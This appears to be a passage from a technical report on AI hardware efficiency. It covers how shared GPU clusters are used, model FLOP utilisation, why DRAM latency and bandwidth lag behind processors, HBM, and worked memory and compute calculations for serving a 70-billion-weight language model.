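The best-known figure for ordinary servers comes from *The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing* (2007), in which two Google engineers, Barroso and Hölzle, wrote that servers are rarely completely idle but mostly run at 10 to 50 per cent of their maximum.

A 2026 report by Cast AI, a company that sells software for managing cloud computing, gives a much lower figure. The company measured tens of thousands of clusters on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds and found that average processor utilisation was 8 per cent, down from 10, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that servers have become emptier since 2007, because Google's engineers described servers run by specialists, while Cast AI measured customers who rent machines and tend to reserve far more than they need. Cast AI benefits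 from publicising this excess because it sells tools to reduce it.

More detailed measurements exist for GPU clusters that many users share. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) examines a Microsoft cluster that trained models for image and speech recognition, among other uses. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba, and *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses monitoring data from a university cluster. The table compares these results with those of Cast AI and of Sheinberg and colleagues, who studied a cluster at Princeton University. The measures differ, so the percentages are not a ranking.

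| Source | Period | Size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | October to December 2017 | thousands of GPUs | common utilisation reading, GPUs in use | 52% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | ten days, autumn 2024 | 319 GPUs | active multiprocessors, whole cluster | 29% |
| Li and colleagues | six months, 2025 | 155,410 GPUs | GPUs allocated to a job | 93% |
| Li and colleagues | same | same | active multiprocessors, median for online services | 6% |
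| Lei and colleagues | February to March 2026 | 756 GPUs | time active, in jobs of two hours or more | 61% |
| Cast AI, in TechRadar | 2026 report | tens of thousands of clusters | average GPU utilisation | 5% |

The Microsoft average probably overstates how much of each chip was working, because it came from the common counter. At Alibaba, nearly every GPU was assigned a job, but the typical online service used very little of its chips. About 70 per cent of the GPU hours for online services went to older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products. Alibaba's Qwen language models used more of their chips, with a median of 26 per cent, and training jobs used the most. The figures leave out the initial training of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

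Clusters with low use often have long queues. At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, even though average compute use was 29 per cent. One reason is that the idle chips may be scattered across machines. If a job takes two of a machine's eight GPUs, the other six can't run a job that needs all eight. Jeon and colleagues attributed 98 per cent of the delays for jobs of more than eight GPUs to this kind of fragmentation.

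Alibaba's cluster had the same problem, and some of its idle GPUs also had too few ordinary processor cores beside them. Li and colleagues calculated that a job asking for eight GPUs and 128 cores could not use 28 per cent of the idle GPUs, compared with 5 per cent for a job asking for one GPU and eight cores. Large jobs also need fast links between their chips. The cluster had enough idle A100s for eight 128-GPU jobs if each job's chips could be anywhere in the cluster, but not enough for even one if all of a job's chips had to share a network switch.

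Once a job has its GPUs, it may leave them idle. Lei and colleagues recorded each GPU's activity every second. In the longer jobs, GPUs had no program loaded for 24 per cent of the time, often because the job was still preparing, such as by downloading a model. For another 15 per cent, they had a program loaded but did almost nothing for stretches of at least five seconds. The remaining 61 per cent is a generous estimate of active time, because a GPU counted as active if just one measure of its arithmetic or memory activity reached 5 per cent.

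Idleness was highest in online serving, where a model stays loaded between requests. These programs were inactive for 61 per cent of the time they were loaded, compared with about 13 per cent for training. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that GPUs reserved for interactive notebooks, in which researchers write and run code a few lines at a time, were idle over 81 per cent of the time.

In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analysed 40 million job records from the Alibaba cluster and found that 52.7 per cent of the jobs never became ready to run, although the machine had enough GPUs for them. Most of the records were for small batch jobs, and a failed job may hold its GPU only briefly, so this figure doesn't mean that half of the cluster's GPU time was lost. Among training jobs, about 92 per cent became ready.

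Small jobs lower many of these averages. Half of the jobs at Princeton kept less than 5 per cent of their multiprocessors active. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used to develop a Japanese medical language model from June 2024 to March 2025. Large jobs there kept their GPUs busy, while small ones spent most of their time below 20 per cent utilisation. Averages from shared clusters are therefore a poor guide to how fully the runs that produce the largest AI models use their hardware.

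### Model FLOP utilisation in large training runs

For large training runs, developers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights processes 1,000 tokens per second for each H100. Each chip then performs 420 trillion useful operations per second, or 42 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion.

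Repeated calculations don't count as useful, so a program can't raise its MFU by doing needless work. Waiting lowers MFU, and very large runs tend to have lower values because their chips wait longer for one another. MFU also depends on which peak the developer uses. The same run would have an MFU of 21 per cent if measured against the H100's 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

Google reported an MFU of about 46 per cent for PaLM, a language model from 2022, and Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. More recent figures for large developers are less reliable. *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, an article on the Polish technology site benchmark.pl, relays a report by The Information that xAI used about 11 per cent of the capacity of its 500,000 to 550,000 chips, while Meta and Google reached 40 to 46 per cent. The article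 doesn't define utilisation, so the xAI figure could reflect chips with no work assigned as well as chips running slowly. It also mentions researchers who inflate their utilisation readings to avoid losing their chips to another team.

If the 11 per cent is comparable with MFU, xAI's 500,000 chips did as much useful work as 55,000 running at peak speed, or about 128,000 running at an MFU of 43 per cent. The second comparison is more realistic, because no large training run comes close to peak speed. By that standard, xAI had about four times as many chips as it needed for the work, rather than nine times.

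### Amdahl's law and idle cores

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, also shows how much time cores spend waiting for steps that can't be divided. Dividing the speed-up by the number of cores *N* gives the share of core time in use:

share in use = 1 / (*N*(1 − *p*) + *p*)

The table shows the result when the cores can divide 95 per cent of the work among themselves (*p* = 0.95).

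| Cores | Speed-up | Share of core time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 16 | 9.1 | 57% |
| 64 | 15.4 | 24% |
| 256 | 18.6 | 7% |

Going from 64 cores to 256 makes the program only 21 per cent faster, and the added cores are idle most of the time. A program can keep about 1,000 processors busy half the time only if no more than about 0.1 per cent of its work must run one step at a time.

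Network delays can also leave every chip in a job idle at once. Sheinberg and colleagues found a 16-GPU job, probably AI training, whose GPUs were idle one-seventh of the time. Its network link was already running at full capacity, so faster GPUs would mostly have spent more time idle.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Suppose a program running on one core spends 5 seconds on steps that can't be divided among cores and 95 seconds on steps that can. If its user runs it on 64 cores with 64 times as much divisible work, the job still takes 100 seconds, and the cores are in use about 95 per cent of the time. Developers do much the same by training models on larger batches, although beyond some size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns. The law also covers only one program at a time, and an operator can give idle cores to another job.

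### How much operators could recover

Alibaba's cluster is good evidence that operators can put idle chips to work. Jobs with guaranteed access held 68 per cent of the GPUs. Alibaba offered the rest at a discount to jobs it could interrupt whenever a guaranteed job needed the chips, which raised the share of GPUs assigned to jobs to 93 per cent. Alibaba also claims that it needs far fewer GPUs when one GPU can serve several language models. According to Tom's Hardware, a months-long trial reduced the number needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213.

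The 82 per cent saving is unlikely to carry over to most clusters. Pooling works best for models that receive occasional bursts of requests, because one can use the chip while the others are idle. A model that is busy all day leaves little time for others to use the chip. Assigning interruptible jobs to more GPUs doesn't guarantee useful work either, since only 44 per cent of the low-priority records that Zhang and Liao examined ever became ready.

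Much of the remaining unused capacity serves a purpose. Barroso and Hölzle attributed low server use partly to the need to allow for sudden peaks in demand, maintenance and machine failures. Alibaba's users gave similar reasons for reserving more GPUs than they normally need. A service that runs at 95 per cent of capacity on an ordinary afternoon has little room for a busy evening or a broken machine. Operators can lend out this spare capacity only if they can take it back quickly.

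Spare capacity also shortens waiting times. Lei and colleagues replayed a log of coding requests on eight GPUs, then concentrated the work on four. Total energy use fell, but the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80 per cent. Some idle time between requests is therefore needed for quick answers, except in batch jobs, where nobody is waiting.

Some chips sit unused because there isn't enough electricity to run them, which better scheduling can't fix. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, relays a Business Insider report that Amazon was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia systems a month while storing some in warehouses until it had enough power for them. In TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, an Nvidia executive estimates that incorrectly configured racks, failures and restarts waste about 10 per cent of an AI data centre's electricity, though Nvidia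 has an interest in selling more efficient systems. Operators could presumably recover some of that electricity through better maintenance.

Idle arithmetic circuits are not spare capacity if a program already uses all of the chip's memory bandwidth, as adding two long lists does. Running a second copy of the program would not raise total output, even with enough idle circuits for it, because each copy would run at about half speed. A different program could use some of the idle circuits if it did many operations per byte and its data fitted into the remaining memory.

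The amount of free GPU memory varies widely. According to figures collected in *Harvest* (2026), GPUs in one cloud provider's inference cluster used 43 per cent of their memory on average, while half the GPUs in a cluster for developing language models used over 75 per cent. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's users rarely shared GPUs, partly because large generative models filled the memory and partly because programs on the same chip slowed each other down.

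Home computers are even harder to use for this kind of work. They have small memories, and their owners may switch them off or need them at any moment. Their connections are also slow. At 100 megabits per second, sending the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model once would take about three hours. The Princeton cluster's links are a thousand times as fast and could send them in 11 seconds, yet GPUs there still had to wait. Home computers are better suited to jobs that split into small, independent pieces.

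The possible gain is therefore much smaller than the unused share suggests. In the illustrative cluster, suppose the operator raised allocation from 80 to 93 per cent, active time from 70 to 80 per cent, and useful speed from 40 to 45 per cent of peak. The share of capacity in use would rise from 22 to about 33 per cent, an increase of about half. Training computation grows roughly fourfold a year, so this would equal three or four months of growth, and the operator could make most of these improvements only once. Counting chips overstates how much work they do, but it still gives the right growth rate as long as the share in use stays the same.

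## Why memory has improved more slowly than processors

Chip makers have mostly designed processors to be fast and memory to be cheap. *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) reports that over one 18-year period, the capacity of ordinary DRAM chips rose 128-fold and their bandwidth about 20-fold, but the delay before a chip delivers data hardly changed. This is largely because of how a DRAM cell stores data.

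### How a DRAM cell works

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, which holds electric charge. A charged capacitor represents 1 and an empty one represents 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline, which all the cells in a column share. A second wire, the wordline, switches on all the transistors in a row at once.

The charge is tiny. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, put it at about 40,000 electrons, in a capacitor of 6 to 7 femtofarads. When the transistor switches on, the charge spreads along the bitline, which has a capacitance of its own of more than 30 femtofarads. Woo, Elsasser and Song (2025), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, give the signal that results:

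change in bitline voltage = (cell voltage − bitline voltage) / (1 + bitline capacitance / cell capacitance)

Suppose a memory cell and its bitline start 0.5 volts apart, and their capacitances are 6 and 30 femtofarads respectively. When they are connected, the bitline's voltage moves by a sixth of that difference, or about 0.08 volts. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline has to detect this change, although random differences between its own transistors can amount to a few hundredths of a volt.

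To read data, the chip first sets the bitlines to a middle voltage, then switches on one wordline, so that a row of 1 or 2 kilobytes shares its charge with the bitlines. The sense amplifiers compare each bitline with an idle neighbour and amplify the difference into a full 1 or 0. This also restores the charge that the read drained from the cells. The chip can then select and send the bytes the processor requested. It must reset the bitlines before it can open another row in the same bank, a block of cells with its own amplifiers.

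Manufacturers could build DRAM with lower latency, but it would cost more. Shorter bitlines respond sooner, but each sense amplifier then serves fewer cells, so the amplifiers take up more of the chip. *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) describes DRAM's high latency as a deliberate trade-off for lower cost. Over the 11 years it examines, the cost per bit fell 16-fold, while two standard measures of latency fell by only 26 and 31 per cent. Chips with lower latency exist, but their price limits them to uses such as high-end networking equipment.

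Progress has since slowed further. Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems*, collected 58 DRAM datasheets published between 1970 and 2021. The delay between opening a row and reading from it fell by 2.66 per cent a year up to 2000 and by 0.81 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015.

Bandwidth was easier to improve than latency because a chip can overlap the work of many banks. According to Woo and colleagues, a single bank that opens a new row for every read uses less than 10 per cent of the data wires' capacity, but several banks taking turns can use all of it. Makers could therefore raise bandwidth by adding banks and speeding up the wires, without making any cell faster. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) reports the same pattern in four technologies. Over 20 to 25 years,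 their bandwidth improved between 120-fold and 2,200-fold, while their latency improved only 4-fold to 20-fold.

### Why the cells are hard to shrink

The charge a capacitor can hold depends on its surface area. DRAM capacitors are narrow cylinders, so the area is roughly proportional to width times height. If engineers halve the width, they have to double the height to keep the same area, which quadruples the ratio of height to width. The capacitors are already about 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres wide. Manufacturers have to etch a deep, straight hole for each one and line it with flawless layers a few nanometres thick.

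They can also accept a smaller capacitance, but this weakens the signal. TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* says that manufacturers would like to stay above 6 or 7 femtofarads. A design study, *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (2026), uses an estimate of 4 for one current generation. At 4 femtofarads, the bitline in the example above would move by 0.06 volts instead of 0.08. The amplifiers also get less accurate as they shrink, which makes the weaker signal harder to read. Logic circuits avoid this problem because each gate passes on a full-strength signal.

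Capacitors also leak, so the chip has to read and rewrite each cell about every 32 milliseconds. In the survey by Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues, this refreshing made memory unavailable 0.4 per cent of the time in 128-megabit chips and 4.5 per cent of the time in 16-gigabit chips.

DRAM density once grew about 100-fold in a decade, but Patel, Koch and Tanj estimate that it only doubled in the decade before 2024. Ma and Patterson note that makers used to quadruple the capacity of a chip every three to six years, but that the next quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten. Makers plan to stand the transistors upright to fit more cells into the same area. But Dayo, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Future of Memory* (2025) that newer manufacturing processes shrink the cell without lowering its cost, and that the cost per byte of DRAM has been flat for over a decade.

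### Connections at the edge of the chip

A faster memory chip would still have to get its data to the processor. Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the bits per second on each wire. A processor's connections to memory usually run along its edges, which don't get longer when engineers fit four times as many arithmetic circuits into the same area. To increase bandwidth, engineers can send data faster over each wire, which takes more energy, or place the connections closer together.

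Dayo and colleagues compare four ways of connecting memory to a processor.

| Connection | Spacing (micrometres) | Energy per bit (femtojoules) | Bandwidth per chip (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires within one chip | 0.028 | 5 | 131 |
| Two chips bonded face to face | 9 | about 600 | 2.5 |
| Microbumps, as in HBM | 36 | about 2,000 | 1.2 |
| Larger solder bumps, as in ordinary DRAM | 730 | about 10,000 | 0.1 |

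Moving data at the speeds accelerators need takes substantial power. At 10,000 femtojoules per bit, moving the H100's 3.35 trillion bytes per second would take about 270 watts, compared with 54 watts at HBM's energy per bit. Woo and colleagues estimate that high-speed memory connections already use more than 40 per cent of the power budget of large processor chips.

Server processors have the same problem. The number of memory modules per processor rose from 8 to 12, and each module got faster, but designers added cores at least as quickly. Dayo and colleagues found that the bandwidth available to each core has stagnated since 2018.

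### How caches hide the delay

A processor running at 3 gigahertz completes 300 clock cycles during a 100-nanosecond read from DRAM. Its caches respond in 1 to 100 cycles. Caches work because programs tend to reuse data soon and to use data stored nearby. A cache therefore keeps recent data and loads a whole block around each item requested. Slides from ERDC, a US Army research centre, compare this to picking up several sizes of socket before crawling under a truck. Processors can also prefetch data by predicting what a program will need and requesting it early.

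Caches fail when a program reads unpredictably from a data set much larger than the cache, as a search through a large network of linked records may do. They also can't help much when a program uses each number only once, as when it adds two long lists. Prefetching can hide the delay in the second case, but bandwidth still limits the speed.

Larger caches would help some of these programs, but caches use SRAM (static random-access memory), which takes up far more space than DRAM. Patel, Koch and Tanj say it costs more than 100 times as much as DRAM per byte. According to *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025), SRAM cells have barely shrunk since the 7-nanometre generation of chips, so designers can't count on smaller transistors to make large caches affordable.

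### The memory wall

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, predicted that even perfect caches would soon stop being enough. They started from the average time a program needs to get a piece of data:

average access time = *p* × (cache access time) + (1 − *p*) × (DRAM access time)

Here *p* is the share of requests that the cache can answer. They assumed that caches would keep pace with processors, so a cache access would always take one cycle. They also assumed an ideal cache, which misses only when a program requests something for the first time. They put these misses at 1 per cent of requests and 4 cycles each, which gives an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 cycles per request.

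They then assumed that processors would get 80 per cent faster each year and DRAM 7 per cent. The delay from a cache miss, measured in processor cycles, would therefore multiply by 1.80/1.07, or about 1.68, each year.

| Year | Cost of a miss (cycles) | Average access time (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | 9,781 | 98.8 |

In most programs at least one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, the processor reaches the next such instruction before memory has finished with the last. A faster processor would then only wait longer. With these numbers, the program hits the wall when a miss costs 401 cycles, in about 2004. (When Gholami and colleagues retell the argument, they treat the 20 per cent as the share of data missing from the cache. In the original it is the share of instructions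 that use memory.)

Wulf and McKee were right that the gap would widen, and it did slow many programs. According to slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips, processors could be idle 65 to 75 per cent of the time in transaction processing and 95 per cent in scientific computing. But Wulf and McKee based their dates on processors improving by 80 per cent a year, and the growth in single-processor speed slowed sharply around 2004. At 3 gigahertz, a cache miss takes about 300 cycles instead of the 9,781 projected for 2010. A modern core can start several instructions per cycle, so it loses more than 300 instructions' worth of work, though still far less than the projection implies. They were also too optimistic about DRAM, whose delays improved by much less than the 7 per cent a year they assumed.

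A more basic objection is that the miss rate isn't fixed. In TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, the computer scientist Anton Ertl points out that first-time misses depend on how much memory a program touches and have little to do with how many instructions it runs. A program that reads one gigabyte in 64-byte blocks and then works on it in the cache for an hour has about 16 million first-time misses. Even if each takes 100 nanoseconds and none overlap, they add up to 1.6 seconds. Designers can also reduce misses by loading larger blocks, and programmers can reorganise their code to reuse what is in the cache. Ertl accepts that some programs are limited by memory, but not that all eventually will be.

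Wulf and McKee's formula also counts the full delay of every cache miss, but processors can keep several reads in progress and meanwhile carry out instructions that don't need the missing data. GPUs go further by switching among thousands of threads, so that some compute while others wait. This hides latency but needs more bandwidth, because more requests are in progress at once. Chips with many cores have a similar problem because the cores share the same connections to memory. *About Memory Bandwidth* (Shalf, 2007) quotes the computer scientist Thomas Sterling's warning that multicore chips put us "on the wrong side of the memory wall", though Shalf didn't think multicore chips had created a new problem.

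Wulf and McKee wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts that computers would stop getting faster. They expected each known remedy to delay the memory wall once without changing the trend. For programs with enough parallel work, those remedies turned much of the latency problem into a bandwidth problem, so for AI accelerators it is more useful to compare arithmetic speed with bandwidth.

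### How quickly the gap has grown

Gholami and colleagues fitted trends to about 20 years of server and AI hardware. Peak arithmetic speed (in FLOP/s) grew 3.0-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to gains of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, so arithmetic speed grew about 600 times as much as memory bandwidth.

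Some of that difference comes from using shorter numbers. The series' baseline is the R10000, a processor from the 1990s, when 32- and 64-bit arithmetic was standard, while makers now advertise AI accelerators by their speed at 16 bits or fewer. The paper doesn't state the precision of each data point, but it attributes a more than tenfold gain in computing speed to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. If the series includes a full factor of ten from this change, computing speed otherwise grew about 6,000-fold, or 2.4-fold every two years, and the gap is 60-fold instead of 600-fold.

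This correction is probably too large, since halving the bits usually only doubles the speed. Much of the tenfold gain presumably came from new circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, which do speed up programs that can use them. Removing only the doubling still leaves a gap of about 300-fold.

Ma and Patterson avoid the problem by comparing Nvidia GPUs at the same precision. Between 2012 and 2022, 64-bit FLOP/s rose 80-fold and memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The table compares these increases with the other estimates over ten years, including Epoch AI's doubling times of 2.3 years for arithmetic and 4.1 years for bandwidth.

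| Estimate | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, precision not stated | 243-fold | 10.5-fold | 23-fold |
| Ma and Patterson, 64-bit | 80-fold | 17-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | 20-fold | 5.4-fold | 3.8-fold |

Arithmetic speed has therefore outgrown bandwidth, but at constant precision the ratio between them has probably grown closer to fourfold or fivefold a decade than 23-fold. AI developers have seen a larger gap because they moved to the shorter number formats whose peak speeds rose most. Those formats also partly eased the demand on bandwidth, since each byte now carries more numbers.

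Memory capacity has also fallen behind. Gene Amdahl's rule of thumb was that a balanced computer needs one byte of memory for each instruction it can perform per second. By this rule, a 486 computer running 70 million instructions per second in 1994 needed 70 megabytes, more than most had. If each operation counts as an instruction, an H100 needs 990 terabytes. It has 80 gigabytes, or one byte for about every 12,000 operations per second.

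That comparison overstates the H100's memory shortfall, because a single instruction on an accelerator can start many operations, and matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Even if each instruction started 1,000 operations, the chip would have only about a twelfth of the memory Amdahl recommended.

### How high-bandwidth memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of cell as ordinary DRAM but has far more connections. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies (individual pieces of silicon) on a base die and connect the layers with through-silicon vias, wires that run vertically through the dies. The stack sits beside the accelerator on an interposer, a piece of silicon whose wiring is much finer than a circuit board's. The short distance between the stack and the accelerator reduces the energy needed to send each bit.

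The following figures from Ma and Patterson are the maximums for each generation. Some products are smaller or slower, including the HBM4 stack described earlier, which has a capacity of 48 GB and a bandwidth of 1,638 GB per second.

| Generation | Year | Data connections | Gigabits per second on each | GB per second per stack | Dies per stack | Capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
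| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose 16-fold over 13 years, or about 1.5-fold every two years. Until HBM4, all of the increase came from faster signals. HBM4 doubled the number of connections and ran each one slightly slower than HBM3E did. Nvidia raised the total further by fitting more stacks to each GPU, from four on the V100 to eight on its Rubin chips, but the space for them along the processor's edge is limited. HBM has done little to reduce latency, because its cells work the same way as those in ordinary DRAM.

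HBM also cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DDR5 memory in 2024, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj. The vertical wires and their surroundings take up so much room that an HBM die is about twice the size of an ordinary die with the same capacity. Stacking also lowers yields, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98 per cent chance of working, 85 per cent of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 72 per cent of 16-layer stacks would.

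These difficulties help explain why the prices of the two kinds of memory moved in opposite directions. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, as makers moved to taller stacks and denser dies. The price of DDR4, an older kind of ordinary DRAM, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The HBM figures come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 value was presumably a forecast. Strong demand for AI chips may have raised HBM prices by more than manufacturing costs rose. DRAM prices also rise and fall in cycles, so a three-year drop is consistent with the view that costs have been flat for a decade. Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long run, despite the surge in all memory prices in 2026. Makers also can't add layers indefinitely. *Towards Memory Specialization*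 reports that the industry's roadmap has stacks growing to about 20 dies, after which packaging becomes too complex and costly.

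## What limits the running of a language model

Whether arithmetic or memory limits the running of a language model depends on the lengths of the prompt and reply and on how many requests the machine serves at once.

A worked example shows how the balance shifts. The model has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, like Meta's Llama 3 70B, and stores every number in 8 bits, or one byte. It is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. It runs on eight H100s, which together have 640 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 26.8 trillion bytes per second and a peak of about 15,800 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

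### Prefill and decode, step by step

The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. In every layer, the chips multiply this list by weight matrices to get the token's queries, keys and values, which are also lists of numbers. In an operation called attention, the chips compare the token's queries with the keys of all the tokens so far, then average those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. They transform the result with more matrix multiplications and pass it to the next layer. After the last layer, they compute a probability for each possible next token.

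Each layer splits the attention computation among heads, which handle 128 numbers each. The example model has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values.

During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together. They read each weight matrix from memory and use it for every token. They also store the keys and values of every token in every layer in the KV cache, because later tokens will need them. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the reply.

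During decode, the chips process only the newest token, but they have to read all the weights again, along with the whole KV cache, to produce one more. They add that token's keys and values to the cache and repeat the process for the next one. The steps can't run in parallel because each needs the token produced by the step before. Without the cache, the chips would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

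### The size of the KV cache

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the formula for the size of the cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. For the example model, this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes per token. A context of 1,000 tokens takes up 0.16 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens takes up 16.4 GB.

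Patel and Singh calculate that the same model's cache takes up 42.9 GB at 128K (131,072) tokens with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers would halve that. The cache's size depends heavily on the model's design. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, has two and a half times as many weights as the example model, but its cache is about 14 times as large per token at the same precision. This is mainly because each of GPT-3's query heads has its own keys and values.

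All the requests in a batch share the weights, but each normally needs its own cache. Lin, Guo and Lin (2026) write in *DAK* that 16 users with 100,000-token contexts can easily need over 100 GB of cache for a 70-billion-weight model. The formula gives a much higher figure, 262 GB, for the example model.

### Time per token

Suppose that *B* requests are in the decode phase together and each has *n* tokens of context. In each step the chips read the weights once and every request's cache once, so

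memory time = (70 GB + *B* × *n* × 163,840 bytes) / bandwidth

The arithmetic consists of one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 140 billion operations per request, plus attention. For each token of context, every query head does 128 multiplications and 128 additions with the key, and as many again with the value. Over 64 heads and 80 layers, that comes to about 2.6 million operations, so

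arithmetic time = *B* × (140 billion + *n* × 2.6 million) / peak FLOP/s

As in the roofline model, each step takes as long as the slower of computation and memory transfer. Each step produces one token for every request. This estimate is a best case, and it leaves out the time the chips need to exchange results.

The same reasoning applies to prefill, where the tokens of the prompt take the place of the batch. The table compares the two phases for a single user.

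| | Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt | One decode step with 1,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Read from memory | 70 GB of weights | 70 GB of weights and 0.16 GB of cache |
| Operations | 141 trillion | 0.14 trillion |
| Added to the cache | 0.16 GB | 0.00016 GB |
| Memory time | 2.6 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic time | 8.9 milliseconds | 0.009 milliseconds |

Prefill does a thousand times as much arithmetic as a decode step for almost the same memory traffic. Prefill is therefore limited by computing power, while decode for one user leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

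### From one user to a full machine

Serving more requests at once raises the use of the arithmetic units, because each weight that arrives from memory then serves the whole batch. Reading the weights takes 2.61 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one short request takes 0.0088. If the caches are small enough to ignore, about 295 requests make the two times equal. (The number would be the same with 16-bit weights and arithmetic. Each weight would take twice as long to read and each operation twice as long to do.)

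The caches soon become too large to ignore. The eight H100s have 570 GB left after storing the 70 GB of weights, enough for 34 caches of 16.4 GB each. The table gives the best possible speeds for this and other cases.

| Requests | Tokens of context for each | GB read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70 | 381 | 381 | 0.3% |
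| 32 | 1,000 | 75 | 356 | 11,400 | 10% |
| 295 | 1,000 | 118 | 226 | 66,800 | 60% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 217 | 123 | 111,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 86 | 310 | 310 | 0.8% |
| 34 | 100,000 | 627 | 43 | 1,450 | 3.7% |

When contexts are 1,000 tokens long, the caches raise the number of requests needed to fill the arithmetic units from 295 to about 900. At 100,000 tokens, 34 users fill the memory, and the hardware runs at less than 5 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate.

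A larger memory would not solve this, because batching does nothing for attention. Each added request brings its own cache to read as well as its own arithmetic. The arithmetic intensity of attention is therefore fixed by the model's design:

operations per byte = 2 × (query heads / key-value heads) / bytes per number

This gives 16 for the example model, while the ridge point of an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic is about 590. When each request has more than roughly 1,500 tokens of context, reading its cache takes longer than doing all its arithmetic, including its arithmetic with the weights. At those lengths, no batch size can keep the arithmetic units fully busy, however much memory the chips have.

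Operators also have to choose between total output and speed for each user. Going from 32 simultaneous requests to 900 raises the machine's output almost tenfold but cuts each user's speed to about a third. The first users added beyond one slow each user only slightly. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) model Llama 3 70B on 128 chips with 4,000-token contexts. They find that adding users can raise the number of tokens per watt almost 30-fold while reducing each user's speed from 2,059 tokens per second to 1,913.

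### The same calculation for newer chips

Davies and colleagues, of Nvidia's research arm, model a generic chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It has 96 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second and a peak of 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. They also model a version with HBM4, which has twice the memory and 4.5 times the bandwidth but the same arithmetic speed. Putting these figures into the formulas above gives the following results for eight chips of each kind.

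| Eight chips | Memory (GB) | Short requests that fill the arithmetic units | Users with 100,000-token contexts | Tokens per second for each | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 | 295 | 34 | 43 | 3.7% |
| Blackwell-based | 768 | 281 | 42 | 42 | 4.0% |
| The same with HBM4 | 1,536 | 63 | 89 | 94 | 19% |

The first two rows are nearly the same because the Blackwell-based chip has slightly more of everything, in similar proportions. Both machines need about 24 milliseconds to read their entire memory once, so when the memory is full, each user waits that long for each token. Davies and colleagues get a similar result of 43 tokens per second, or about 23 milliseconds per token, when users with 128,000-token contexts fill the memory of the Blackwell-based chips.

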